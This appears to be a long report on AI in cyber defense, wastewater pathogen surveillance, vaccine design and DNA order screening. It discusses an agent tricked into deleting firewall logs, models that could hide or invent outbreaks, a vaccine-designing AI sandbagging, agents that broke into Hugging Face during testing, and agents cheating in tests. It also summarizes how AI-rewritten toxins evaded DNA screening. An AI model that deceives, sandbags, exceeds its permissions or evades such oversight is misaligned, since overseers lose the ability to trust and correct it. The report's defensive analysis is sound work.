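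Most published doubts about the plan concern the state of the networks. In Lagonsin (2026), *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that nearly a third of government IT is outdated. Routers between office and industrial networks often go unpatched because neither network's team considers them its job. Krell argues that an AI agent cannot repair a machine its owners have lost track of. Michael Jepson, who leads a team of security testers at CybaVerse, told Computer Weekly that the organizations he sees suffer mainly from weak passwords, poor monitoring and bad configuration. Both men, like most of the plan's critics, work for companies that sell security services.

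AI can find forgotten machines by the traffic they produce, a use that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends, but it cannot decide which team should own the router. In Lagonsin's article, Seemant Sehgal of BreachLock raises a more direct worry about trust by asking whether autonomous repair will work as well in live infrastructure as in controlled tests.

The July plan gave no timeline, although GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, had spoken of having the system operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

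### Why defenders cannot simply copy attackers

Two months later, Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the same agency, the NCSC, explained in *One does not simply defend agentically* why much of this is hard. He began with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. According to the summary of the argument in Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, attackers get a clear sign of success when their exploit works, and AI does well at tasks with such signs, but defenders often get none. An attacker also loses little from a failed attempt, while a defender experiments on the systems that need protecting. A patch may disconnect remote staff, or a new firewall rule may stop part of the business. Chismon remarks that some board members would see little difference between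 such an outage and an attack. He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, lists political problems that an AI product does not solve. Someone still has to find money to replace an old server, agree on a time for patching, or approve a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break.

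This argument applies better to long-term improvements than to an attack in progress. When an AI isolates the laptop that is copying the hospital's files, the copying stops, which is a fairly clear sign of success. Managers can also settle the political question in advance by deciding which machines an AI may isolate at night and who will answer for its mistakes. Chismon does not rule out such uses, but he thinks the problem of making autonomous defense safe enough to rely on is unsolved. He suggests starting with tasks like summarizing threat reports for human analysts.

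### The Five Eyes guidance

The security agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) had issued stricter joint guidance in May 2026. The document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, tells organizations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

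One of its examples is an agent that installs security patches on a company's devices. To make this easy, the company lets the agent write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply the patch everywhere and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying evidence of who entered and left the network.

An agent tricked into deleting logs could still be perfectly aligned, because it is doing what a user asked and the request sounds like routine maintenance. The mistake was giving it permission to delete logs when its job was to install patches. The agencies recommend running agents where they cannot write to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. Either rule would protect the logs even if the agent were tricked in the same way.

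Read literally, the Five Eyes guidance would rule out most of the work described here, because a network's logs are sensitive and isolating a hospital server is not a low-risk task. Yet in the same month, the Australian Signals Directorate suggested that AI could carry out several response plans at once at machine speed, with people overseeing the high-impact decisions. The Five Eyes guidance also recommends "graduated autonomy", in which an agent gets more independence as its operators learn its limits. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that autonomy should grow only as confidence and assurance mature.

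An attack may finish before a person can approve the response. If the thief with the clerk's password needs ten minutes to copy the patient records and the analyst on call needs thirty to wake up and read the alert, approval will come too late to stop the theft. This threat is still partly a forecast. In July the NCSC had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack covering every stage of a real intrusion, SecurityWeek reported. Google's discovery of exploit_agent in November shows that attackers have since automated the path from a published patch to a break-in. But Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that officials had still not observed a rise in exploitation matching the surge in newly discovered flaws. Defenders, meanwhile, have already caused outages. It would still be a mistake to wait for the attacks before building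 the response, because an organization needs months of practice to learn where its AI goes wrong.

### Automatic only where reversible

One compromise is to let the AI take reversible actions alone and require approval for the rest. The Australian Signals Directorate would allow autonomous actions only if they are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. Common responses to attacks differ considerably in how well they meet this standard.

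| Response | How to undo it | What the undoing does not restore |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a user for a second proof of identity | Nothing to undo | A few seconds |
| Isolate an office laptop | Reconnect it | An hour or so of someone's work |
| Block a domain | Remove it from the list | Orders or payments lost in the meantime |
| Revoke a key that programs use to sign in | Issue a new key and install it in each program | Whatever those programs should have done meanwhile |
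| Isolate the patient records server | Reconnect it | Treatment that doctors delayed or got wrong |
| Wipe an infected machine | Restore a backup | Recent data and evidence of the attack |

Whether an action can be reversed is a poor guide on its own. An engineer can reconnect the records server in a minute, but by then a patient may already have received the wrong drug. Scale also matters, because an action that is easy to reverse on one laptop could take days to reverse on 10,000, especially if the technicians' own laptops are among them. CrowdStrike could withdraw its update, but that did not undo the effects. Someone also has to notice a mistake before they can reverse it, so the AI must not be able to alter the record of what it did.

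Chismon's blog offers a fuller test, based on an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. An AI that isolates one office laptop at a time does well on all five, even if it is sometimes wrong and attackers sometimes fool it. Graded autonomy does reconcile caution with speed here, because the hospital gets a response within seconds and a limit on how many laptops the AI can isolate keeps a hijacked or badly flawed model from doing much harm. The AI needs to be right often enough for staff to tolerate it, which is a much lower standard than trustworthiness.

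The compromise fails when the attacker is already on the records server. Every minute of delay exposes more patients' data, isolating the server by mistake could hurt someone on a ward, and neither can be undone. Before letting an AI decide alone, the hospital would need good reason to believe that the AI is accurate and that an attacker cannot steer it, and no current test establishes the second.

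The hospital can make the decision easier by changing the network instead of the AI. If it keeps a separate read-only copy of the records, doctors can still look up allergies and prescriptions while the main server is offline. If the AI then isolates the server by mistake, doctors have to write notes on paper for a few hours, so the hospital can reasonably leave that decision to an imperfect AI at three in the morning.

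## AI in pathogen surveillance and the data it must see

An AI that monitors for new diseases needs much less authority than one that defends a network, because it only reads data and reports what it finds, and health officials decide what to do. But it may need to read a lot of data, which can reveal the illnesses, movements and even DNA of people who never agreed to a test. If the AI misses an outbreak, people may not notice until hospitals fill up.

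### From sample to alarm

Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients have the same strange symptoms. *Detection of Asymptomatically Spreading Pathogens* (Kaufman, 2024) describes a "stealth" pandemic that they would discover too late, such as one caused by an airborne virus that, like HIV, spreads long before it makes people ill. Kaufman co-leads the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which began at MIT and is now SecureBio Detection, part of the biosecurity organization SecureBio. The project looks for such viruses in sewage and nasal swabs.

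One sewage sample from a treatment plant can cover a whole city. Sewage from airplanes covers travelers, and *New preprint* (McLaren, 2026) describes work on airplane sewage with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Hospitals can also supply samples, but only from people who already feel ill enough to seek care. Most sewage programs test for chosen viruses with PCR, which copies a particular sequence until there is enough to measure. The Observatory uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample without choosing target organisms in advance. This produces billions of reads, each a short fragment of genetic code.

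Software then compares the reads with the genomes of known viruses. This detects known viruses such as measles, but not a virus that nobody has seen before. To catch an engineered virus, the Observatory looks for junctions, places where a read abruptly stops matching a known virus partway through. Software can also track growth, because infections rise roughly exponentially early in an epidemic. A sequence that keeps doubling therefore deserves attention even if no database contains it. Kaufman considers this signal the hardest for an attacker to avoid, but in 2024 the project did not yet have enough data to use it for unknown sequences.

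All of this is text matching, counting and curve fitting, which ordinary software and statistics can handle. But the statistics need care. Nauta, McManus and colleagues (2023) found in *Early detection of local SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks by wastewater surveillance* that wastewater readings vary even when the number of infected people stays the same, so a doubling in one week is weak evidence that infections have risen.

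AI helps check sequencing reads when software flags more than people can review. SecureBio (2026) gives flagged reads to frontier AI models, along with a rubric and access to BLAST, a tool for searching databases of known sequences. The models settle the clear cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80%. Researchers are also training models on sewage data to spot anything that does not belong there. This is harder for AI because an unknown pathogen may be unlike anything in the training data, and biological models still do poorly on such cases, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026).

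Scientists examine whatever the models flag. If a finding looks serious, they can take another sample and confirm it by PCR before health officials warn the public, distribute tests or recommend masks and cleaner indoor air. *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection* argues that an alarm about a stealth virus would probably come too late to stop it by isolating infected people, but that even an alarm after one person in 100 has caught it would have major benefits.

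### How much sequencing an early warning needs

The answer depends mainly on how rare the virus is in the sample. SecureBio's researchers measure this with RA(1%), the share of reads that come from a virus in a week when 1% of people catch it. For the virus that causes Covid-19, *Detecting genetically engineered viruses* uses an estimate of one read in 7.7 million. If a laboratory sequences *N* reads and *w* percent of people catch the virus that week, it should find about

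*N* × RA(1%) × *w*

reads from the virus. Suppose the laboratory sequences 25 billion read pairs a week (the machine reads each fragment from both ends), which costs about $1.5 million a year. In a week when 1% of people catch a Covid-like virus, it should collect about 3,250 viral reads. If someone has engineered the virus, the software would recognize a junction in only about 1.2% of them, which leaves 39.

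The alarm should come well before that. If infections double every week, about half of all infections so far happened in the past week. When 0.1% of the population has caught the virus, 0.05% caught it this week, and the laboratory should find about 160 viral reads, two of them with a recognizable junction. It should have found one the week before. The system needs to see the same junction in two samples, so samples taken by about this point would trigger the alarm. Laboratory work and analysis take another five days, during which the total grows to about 0.16%. The Observatory's own simulation gave a median of 0.2%, or 2,000 people in a city of a million, and 0.5% or more in one run in ten.

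Speed matters as much as the amount of sequencing. In this example, a laboratory that took fourteen days would report the virus when 0.4% of people had caught it, and one that took three days would report it at about 0.13%. Without faster reporting, the same improvement would require about three times as many reads.

Other viruses may be much harder to find. Kaufman estimates that influenza is 10 to 100 times rarer in sewage than the Covid virus, so the same system might not detect a flu-like virus until it had infected at least 2% of the population. Estimates for a single virus also vary with the sewer and the laboratory. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues used data from three American studies to calculate the cost of collecting 100 reads of a virus before it had infected 1% or 0.01% of people.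 The table gives yearly costs for one site.

| Source of data | Norovirus, 1% | Norovirus, 0.01% | Covid virus, 1% | Covid virus, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California | $52,200 | $141,000 | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Another California study | $86,800 | $144,000 | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Ohio | $141,000 | $5.91 million | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

Norovirus is cheap to detect because it infects the gut. Laboratories can detect the Covid virus more cheaply by using molecular probes to pick out chosen viruses before sequencing. In the two California studies, the probes cut the cost of detection at 0.01% to $287,000 and $69,100. But the probes match known viruses and may make the system less sensitive to an unknown one.

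Nasal swabs, by contrast, can miss a virus that few people carry. Kaufman estimates that if 1% of people had caught Covid that week, about one read in 5,000 from the pooled swabs of 200 people would come from the virus, so the sequencing is cheap. But when only 0.1% of people are infected, a pool of 200 has an 18% chance of including any of them.

The Observatory's rule of waiting for a second sighting reduces false alarms. Fragments sometimes join by accident in the laboratory and look like engineered junctions, but the same accident seldom happens twice. In 35 billion read pairs of sewage, the software raised 14 alerts. Eight were accidental joins between gut viruses and bacteria, and five came from gaps in the reference databases. The last was an engineered sequence, a harmless laboratory tool derived from HIV that had probably contaminated the sample.

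Without the rule, the software would have raised about 12,000 alerts, too many for people to check. But the rule roughly doubles the sequencing needed. An AI that could reliably sort the alerts would make the rule unnecessary, so it would be worth about as much as doubling the sequencing budget. If infections double weekly, that would provide about a week's more warning. A program that does not trust AI with this job can still use the rule to detect a pathogen, but about a week later.

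### Programs in operation

CASPER, a network of laboratories that includes SecureBio, is the largest American program of this kind. According to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026), by the end of 2025 the network had sampled 27 sites in nine states, covering 13 million people, and detected H5N1 bird flu during the first outbreaks in dairy cattle. Lungfish (2026), a research group in the network, reports finding measles in the sewage of two states before doctors had reported any cases.

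SecureBio describes one measles detection that came from a single case among more than a million people, but points out that nobody knows how many other cases the network missed. Another reason for caution is that sequencing counts for the Covid virus in one study explained less than half of the variation in PCR measurements, according to a review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints.

As of March 2026, CASPER's fastest result took seven days from sample to notification. The OpenAI Foundation has since granted SecureBio $17.2 million to cut the usual time from fourteen days to three and raise weekly sequencing to 80 billion read pairs, according to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*.

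The World Health Organization's main system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), scans news, social media and, in some countries, local radio for reports of unusual illness, rather than analyzing genetic material. Version 2.0 launched in October 2025 with more AI built in (EIOS, 2025), and 120 countries use the system, according to UNRIC's *German Health Minister Nina Warken and WHO Hub in Berlin highlight 2025*. In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), Etien Luc Koua of WHO's African office credits epidemic intelligence with cutting detection time from seven days to two. Health workers in the Democratic Republic of Congo use EIOS daily in the current Ebola outbreak.

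WHO (2026) wants every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand new threats within 24 hours of their appearance. Neither EIOS nor sequencing can do this for a stealth virus. EIOS would find no news about an illness that nobody had noticed, and sequencing takes days even after the virus is common enough to find.

### What the data reveal about people

In November 2025, SecureBio found mumps virus in sewage downstream from an international airport. Its sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so it probably came from someone who had received the vaccine shortly before flying in. The sequence alone does not identify the traveler, but someone who also had passenger lists and foreign vaccination records might narrow the search to a few people.

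Health agencies have good reasons to combine different kinds of data. UNRIC describes WHO's plans to link health data with information on travel, population movement, animals and climate. Pharmacy sales can also give an early hint of illness. The same data could do a lot of harm if others obtained it.

| Data | Use in surveillance | Harm if leaked or repurposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sewage sequences | Finding infections before people see a doctor | Blame or heavier policing for a neighborhood |
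| Swab sequences | Finding respiratory viruses with little sequencing | Exposure of the DNA of people who gave swabs |
| Health records and contact lists | Linking cases and tracing who met whom | Stigma, lost jobs, blackmail |
| Travel and location data | Predicting where a disease will arrive next | Stalking, immigration arrests, tracking of dissidents |
| Purchases | Spotting a run on cough medicine | Exposure of a pregnancy, an addiction or HIV treatment |

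Sewage can reveal a lot about a population's health and drug use. Lungfish reports that it can show spikes in the use of cough syrup. Researchers have monitored it for illegal drugs since around 2000, according to *Comparative Analysis of Viral Communities in Hospital, University and Urban Wastewater*. Prakash, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, persistence, and rising prevalence of oncogenic viruses revealed by wastewater metagenomics*, used it to track viruses that cause cancer. Kohle, Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Metagenomic analysis of sewage for surveillance of bacterial pathogens*, list as an advantage that sewage monitoring does not require ethical approval, but that is easier to defend when the samples come from a city than when they come from a single dormitory.

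Human DNA poses a greater privacy risk in swabs than in sewage. Much of the genetic material in a nasal swab comes from the person swabbed, and enough of it could identify that person or a relative through a DNA database. Pooling swabs from several people makes identification harder, and sewage makes it harder still because it mixes DNA fragments from many thousands of people.

These harms can all happen even when the AI works perfectly. An aligned model may read a contact list exactly as health officials intended, but a hacker could still steal the list from the same server, or a later government could use it to find migrants. Better alignment would not prevent either harm. Deleting the list would, but it would not stop an AI from giving officials false information about an outbreak.

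### A hidden outbreak or an invented one

Like the AI that screens a hospital's security alerts, SecureBio's models influence what experts see, so a model that filtered out the junction from an engineered virus could keep them from noticing an outbreak. But unlike an intruder, who may leave no further traces, an epidemic leaves more every week, which gives later chances to detect it.

An ordinary program could take advantage of this by counting the flags that the models dismiss and sending a person any that keep recurring. If it waited for eight sightings of a junction instead of two, a wrongly dismissed alarm in the example of the Covid-like virus would come about two weeks late, after four times as many people had caught the virus. That delay is serious, but the program would still limit the damage an untrustworthy model can do.

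Laboratories can also test for missed alarms by adding material the system should detect. *Testing genetic engineering detection with spike-ins* describes adding three engineered particles derived from HIV to real sewage. According to Kaufman, the software flagged 79% to 89% as many reads as an ideal detector would have. That experiment tested the junction software, but unannounced samples of the same kind could test the AI that reviews its flags. Such tests would be less useful against an attacker who knows the model's blind spot.

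An invented outbreak is easier to expose because any report of one must cite a sequence. *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends repeat sampling and confirmation by another method, such as PCR, after any unexpected signal. These checks may take a few days, but a false alarm could close borders and make people less willing to believe the next alarm.

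Confirming a detection in other laboratories does not rule out a hoax if the sequence really is in the sewer. Kohle and colleagues flushed harmless bacteria down a toilet to test whether sequencing could detect them at a treatment plant serving 36,000 people. Someone who wanted to cause a panic could do the same with fragments of an engineered virus. Every laboratory might then detect the fragments, and only tests on people would show that nobody was infected.

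Faking an outbreak is easier in a system that reads the news. A few dozen invented posts about deaths in a border town could mislead an AI much as a planted log entry could. People who use EIOS are supposed to verify its signals, and a call to the local hospital would expose this hoax. In August 2026, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre likewise concluded from exploratory work that AI gathers scattered outbreak reports faster than people do but still needs human oversight (*AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential*).

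### How far access can be narrowed

The easiest protection is to remove human reads before the AI processes the data. Software compares each read with the human genome and deletes the matches. This takes some computing time but should reduce sensitivity only slightly for most viruses. The exception is a virus that someone has engineered to carry a human gene. A read that spans the junction between the viral and human sequences would partly match the human genome, so a strict filter would delete the evidence of engineering. A filter that keeps reads with a partial match to a virus would avoid this, but it would also keep a few human fragments.

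Laboratories can also analyze data where they collect it and send out only the results. This can reduce sensitivity, depending on what they send. Suppose ten cities each expect 0.2 reads of a suspicious junction this week, and an alarm requires two. If they pool their reads, they have about a 59% chance of raising the alarm. If at least one city must find two reads on its own, the chance falls to about 16%. The cities can recover almost all of the lost sensitivity by sharing each suspicious junction the first time it appears. Sharing it reveals little about anyone because it is only a short piece of viral sequence.

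Health records are harder to share safely. In federated learning, each hospital trains a shared model on its own records and sends out only the changes to the model. This training happens in advance, so it need not delay an alarm. The changes to the model can still reveal details about unusual patients, so designers often add random noise, which can also hide small signals. The same trade-off arises when a hospital publishes a daily count of unexplained pneumonias. Under differential privacy, a mathematical standard for such noise, a strict setting (ε = 0.1) gives the count a typical error of about 14, enough to hide a cluster of five patients. At ε = 1 the error is about 1.4 and the cluster stands out, but the patients get less protection.

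Secure enclaves protect data without adding noise. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner and lets outsiders verify which program is running. A hospital could let a health agency's model read full records inside an enclave and release only a list of suspicious clusters. The model loses no sensitivity, and the extra computing time is small compared with the days that sequencing takes. However, the hospital has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken into enclaves. An enclave also doesn't stop a model from giving wrong answers.

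A second laboratory can repeat the analysis. If the two laboratories split a fixed sequencing budget, each gets half the reads. If both must find the virus before the alarm is raised, and infections double weekly, the alarm comes about a week later. Disagreements may also be hard to interpret. *Wastewater Metavirome Diversity* examines inconsistent results from repeated samples and differences between software tools. Chance can cause a disagreement, since a laboratory that would find two junction reads on average will find none about one time in seven.

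It is usually cheaper to freeze part of every sample and have the second laboratory run a PCR test only when the first reports a detection. This exposes invented outbreaks but not hidden ones. To look for hidden outbreaks, the second laboratory needs all the nonhuman reads and should use different software and a different AI model. The Observatory withheld its junction detector's code because an attacker could use it to design a virus that the detector would miss, so outsiders would have to write their own detector. That takes more work than rerunning the original, but a separate detector is less likely to miss the same virus.

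## AI in vaccine design and DNA order screening

An AI that designs a vaccine or treatment only proposes a molecule, and people test that molecule before any patient depends on it. This makes design one of the safer defensive jobs to give to an AI that nobody fully trusts, unless an emergency cuts the tests short. But the same AI could help someone design a biological weapon, so defenders need ways to control who can use it and who can turn its designs into physical DNA.

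### Testing the design instead of trusting the designer

In November 2026, OpenAI published laboratory results for small proteins that its GPT-6.2 model had designed to attach to five human proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs bound, or about 11%. Eighteen of the 35 were for the same target, and another target had only one. Specialized biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test, so the results do not reflect GPT-6.2's ability alone.

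The 287 failures wasted some laboratory time but harmed nobody. At this success rate, a laboratory that tests 26 designs has a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. If the AI succeeded only 1% of the time, the laboratory would have to test about 300 designs for the same chance. An unreliable AI designer therefore makes the work more expensive but not much more dangerous. Testing also lets the laboratory reject a protein that does not bind, whether the model made a mistake or someone tampered with the model.

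Binding is only the first test, and Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on potency or toxicity. A promising vaccine or drug is next tested in cells and animals, then usually in three phases of human trials. The first checks safety in a few dozen people, the second looks at doses and early signs of benefit in hundreds, and the third typically compares the product with a placebo in thousands. No drug designed entirely by AI had passed the third phase by April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

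These checks lose much of their value if the AI that designed the vaccine also runs them. For example, if a company asked the same model to summarize reports of side effects, the model could influence the evidence used to judge its own design.

### What trials miss

Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a vaccine seriously harms one recipient in 100,000, a trial that vaccinates 15,000 people has only about a 14% chance of including at least one case. The same vaccine would harm 10,000 people if a billion received it. This happened on a smaller scale, without AI, in 1976, when the American swine flu vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyze people, in roughly one recipient in 100,000. The government stopped the program after vaccinating about 45 million people. Trials can also miss harms that appear only after researchers stop following the volunteers.

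A misaligned or corrupted AI might try to cause this kind of harm, but to succeed it would have to predict rare or delayed effects in the human body that scientists cannot predict. A model whose designs bind about one time in nine is far from able to do that, though this is less reassuring as models improve.

A trial also can't reveal a better vaccine that the AI never proposed. The AI might be deliberately performing below its ability, known as sandbagging, or it might not have found the better design. Comparing several AI designers helps. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) contrasts GPT-6.2's result with the 19% success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model. Those figures come from separate experiments, so they are a poor guide to which model is better. A laboratory would learn much more by giving both models the same targets, although it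 still wouldn't know whether both had missed a better design. Many people could die if an AI withheld a better vaccine, but people would usually be no worse off than if they had never used the AI.

### A vaccine in 100 days

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to have a vaccine ready for emergency use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it was giving CEPI access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology research.

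Faster design alone would save little time. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within about two days of getting the virus's genome. Britain authorized Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine, the first to succeed in a large trial, 326 days after the genome was published. Testing and manufacturing took up most of the time in between. The US regulator wanted companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. With two doses three weeks apart, that takes about 80 days, which would leave about 20 days of a 100-day schedule for everything else.

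CEPI therefore plans to do much of the testing before an outbreak. Developers would test prototype vaccines against whole families of viruses, then swap in the part specific to the new virus. Regulators already do something similar for flu, approving vaccines updated for new strains each year without another large trial. An AI that chooses only the new part has less room to cause harm than one that invents a new type of vaccine, for which no earlier trials would exist.

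An emergency vaccine also needs less trust when the disease is more dangerous. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of catching the disease in the next two months, and it kills one in 200 people who catch it. Without a vaccine, that person's risk of dying from it is one in 2,000. If a trial gives the vaccine to *n* people and it kills none of them, researchers can be 95% confident that its risk of death is below about 3/*n*, at least for deaths that occur during the trial. With 15,000 people, the limit is one in 5,000, so a vaccine that works well is the safer choice even if its risk is that high. With 3,000 people, the limit is one in 1,000, which is twice the risk from the disease. The two risks are equal at about 6,000 people. After a smaller trial, researchers have to rely partly on experience with similar vaccines, or on trust in the designer, to justify using the vaccine.

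Officials can recover some of the lost safety by vaccinating in stages, much as CrowdStrike now releases its detection rules. If a million people at high risk go first, a harm that affects one in 100,000 should appear in about ten of them. If it appeared quickly, doctors might notice it before a billion people were vaccinated. So a 100-day schedule need not remove every check, but it moves some to before the outbreak and others to after people start relying on the vaccine.

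### How companies screen DNA orders

Laboratories often make a designed protein by ordering DNA that encodes it, so a company that makes DNA can refuse to supply it for a dangerous design, whether a person or an AI created the design. The company's software compares the order with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the company may also check who the customer is. If the software finds a match, an employee typically investigates and decides whether to fill the order.

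A DNA order may contain a trade secret, and a list of hazardous sequences could help an attacker if it were public. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) presents SecureDNA, a free system that compares orders with the list while keeping both private.

The DNA company's software cuts the order into short pieces and scrambles each one with a hash, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The hazard list goes through the same process, so identical pieces produce identical hashes. With an ordinary hash, someone could hash every possible short piece and use the results to look up the original of any scrambled piece. SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key, held by separate servers that help with the scrambling without receiving the original pieces.

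In a toy example with ordinary numbers, the company represents a piece of its order as 5, picks 3 as a random number and sends the key server 5³, or 125. The server's secret key is 2, so it squares 125 and returns 15,625. The company takes the cube root to undo its own step, which gives 25, or 5². If the same piece is on the hazard list, the database also contains 25, and the two match. The company gets this result without either side sending the other its secret number. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which the intermediate numbers do not reveal the secrets.

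Anyone who obtained the whole key could test guesses until they had reconstructed the orders and the list, so SecureDNA splits the key into shares held by several servers. In one arrangement that Baum and colleagues describe, any three of five servers can do the calculation together, but the shares on any two reveal nothing about the key. The servers regularly change their shares, so a hacker would have to break into three of them between changes. The servers also limit how many pieces a company can submit, which makes guessing impractical.

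| Party | What it handles | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| DNA company | The customer's order | Which pieces match a hazard |
| Key servers | Disguised pieces | Nothing about the order or the list |
| Database | Hashed order and hashed list | The order's length, any matches, and possibly pieces it shares with other orders |

The database returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", along with a signed and dated certificate, so the company can later prove that it screened the order against a particular version of the list. The result is only advice for a DNA company's staff, who make the decision, but it is final on a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Laboratories with permission to work on a hazard can obtain a digital exemption.

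Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million base pairs (the letters of DNA) from real orders in the United States, Europe and China. It denied 0.41% of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. The developers ran this test themselves, and it measured the rate of false alarms, not how many hazards the system misses.

SecureDNA screens DNA orders only for exact matches to a list prepared in advance, so no AI has to judge an order. The list includes variants of hazards that, according to predictions, might still be dangerous.

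### The toxins that AI rewrote

In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could help dangerous proteins get past the screening software then in use. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* explains that the researchers used open-source AI tools to generate thousands of altered versions of a toxin, most of which might have evaded screening. The experiment took place entirely on computers, so it did not establish how many of the altered proteins would be toxic.

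The researchers handled the discovery like a software flaw. They began the project in late 2023 and spent ten months working confidentially with DNA companies and biosecurity organizations on a fix, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. They published only after companies had widely adopted the fix. Horvitz, the Microsoft chief scientific officer who led the project, writes in *The Paraphrase Project* that the updated software was much better at detecting the altered proteins most likely to keep their function.

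Some developers now want to use AI in the screening itself. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first organizations in OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program, is building a system that analyzes what an ordered sequence might do and writes a threat assessment. How trustworthy the AI must be depends on whether it can dismiss warnings from existing list-based software. If it can only add warnings, its mistakes delay some harmless orders or leave screening no better than before. If it can also dismiss them, a flawed or hijacked model could let through an order that the existing software would have stopped.

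Governments are starting to require screening. On November 5, 2026, the United States issued a policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers that check both customers and orders. The rules will take effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI urges Congress to extend the system beyond federally funded science. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030, according to Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) in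 *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers, including vaccine designers.

### Who may use the most capable models

An AI model with enough biological knowledge to help design a vaccine also has knowledge that would be useful to an attacker. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that, with OpenAI's biological content filters turned off, the model scored higher than any earlier one on three of four tests of relevant knowledge. Filters can keep much of this knowledge from the public, but they may also block a vaccine researcher who has a good reason to ask.

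OpenAI's solution is to give vetted organizations fewer restrictions. It trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated questions about biology, although the model should still refuse requests that would help make a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls trusted access the primary safeguard. OpenAI checks that applicants do legitimate research and can control who uses the model before approving them. Customers must give their staff only the access they need, and OpenAI monitors for misuse and can withdraw access. It does not use automatic filters to block dangerous answers in real time. Users include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on treatments and vaccines for new biological threats. A separate program, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, gives vetted organizations access to the company's mainline models for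 biology.

Trusted access makes misuse less likely, but it doesn't make the model's advice more reliable, so laboratories still have to test that advice. A dishonest employee or a stolen password at any approved organization could also give an attacker the less restricted model. Monitoring may show OpenAI what a defense laboratory is working on. SecureDNA avoids that problem because it only has to look for matches, while deciding whether a conversation is helping someone build a weapon usually requires reading it.

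Another approach is to keep the most hazardous data out of training. According to Axios, an international group of over 100 scientists wants stricter limits on training AI with sensitive biological data. Such limits would offer some protection even if someone stole a model or removed its safeguards. They matter most for open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw access after publishing them.

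Limited evidence suggests that the choice of training data affects what a model can do. OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 extra training in biology, but none specifically in virology. The model matched or beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every biological and chemical risk evaluation except one, which tested virology troubleshooting. However, a model may infer some of the omitted information, and omitting it also makes the model less useful for vaccine development.

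Restricted data can still be available to some scientists. Microsoft's team gave its sensitive data and code to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit. Scientists who want them must say who they are and what they plan to do, and a committee of experts reviews each request. Approved users sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality, and IBBIS can release material more widely once the risk subsides. A vaccine laboratory could get hazardous training data in the same way, but it would have to guard any model it trained on the data as carefully as the data.

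## How current AI systems behave when given tools and authority

An AI agent that patches software or responds to attacks can use its tools in ways its owner never intended. The best current models rarely do this on ordinary tasks. Other models do it in more than half of test runs, and even a well-behaved model may do so when its task is impossible or the agents around it cheat. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

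### How often agents cheat

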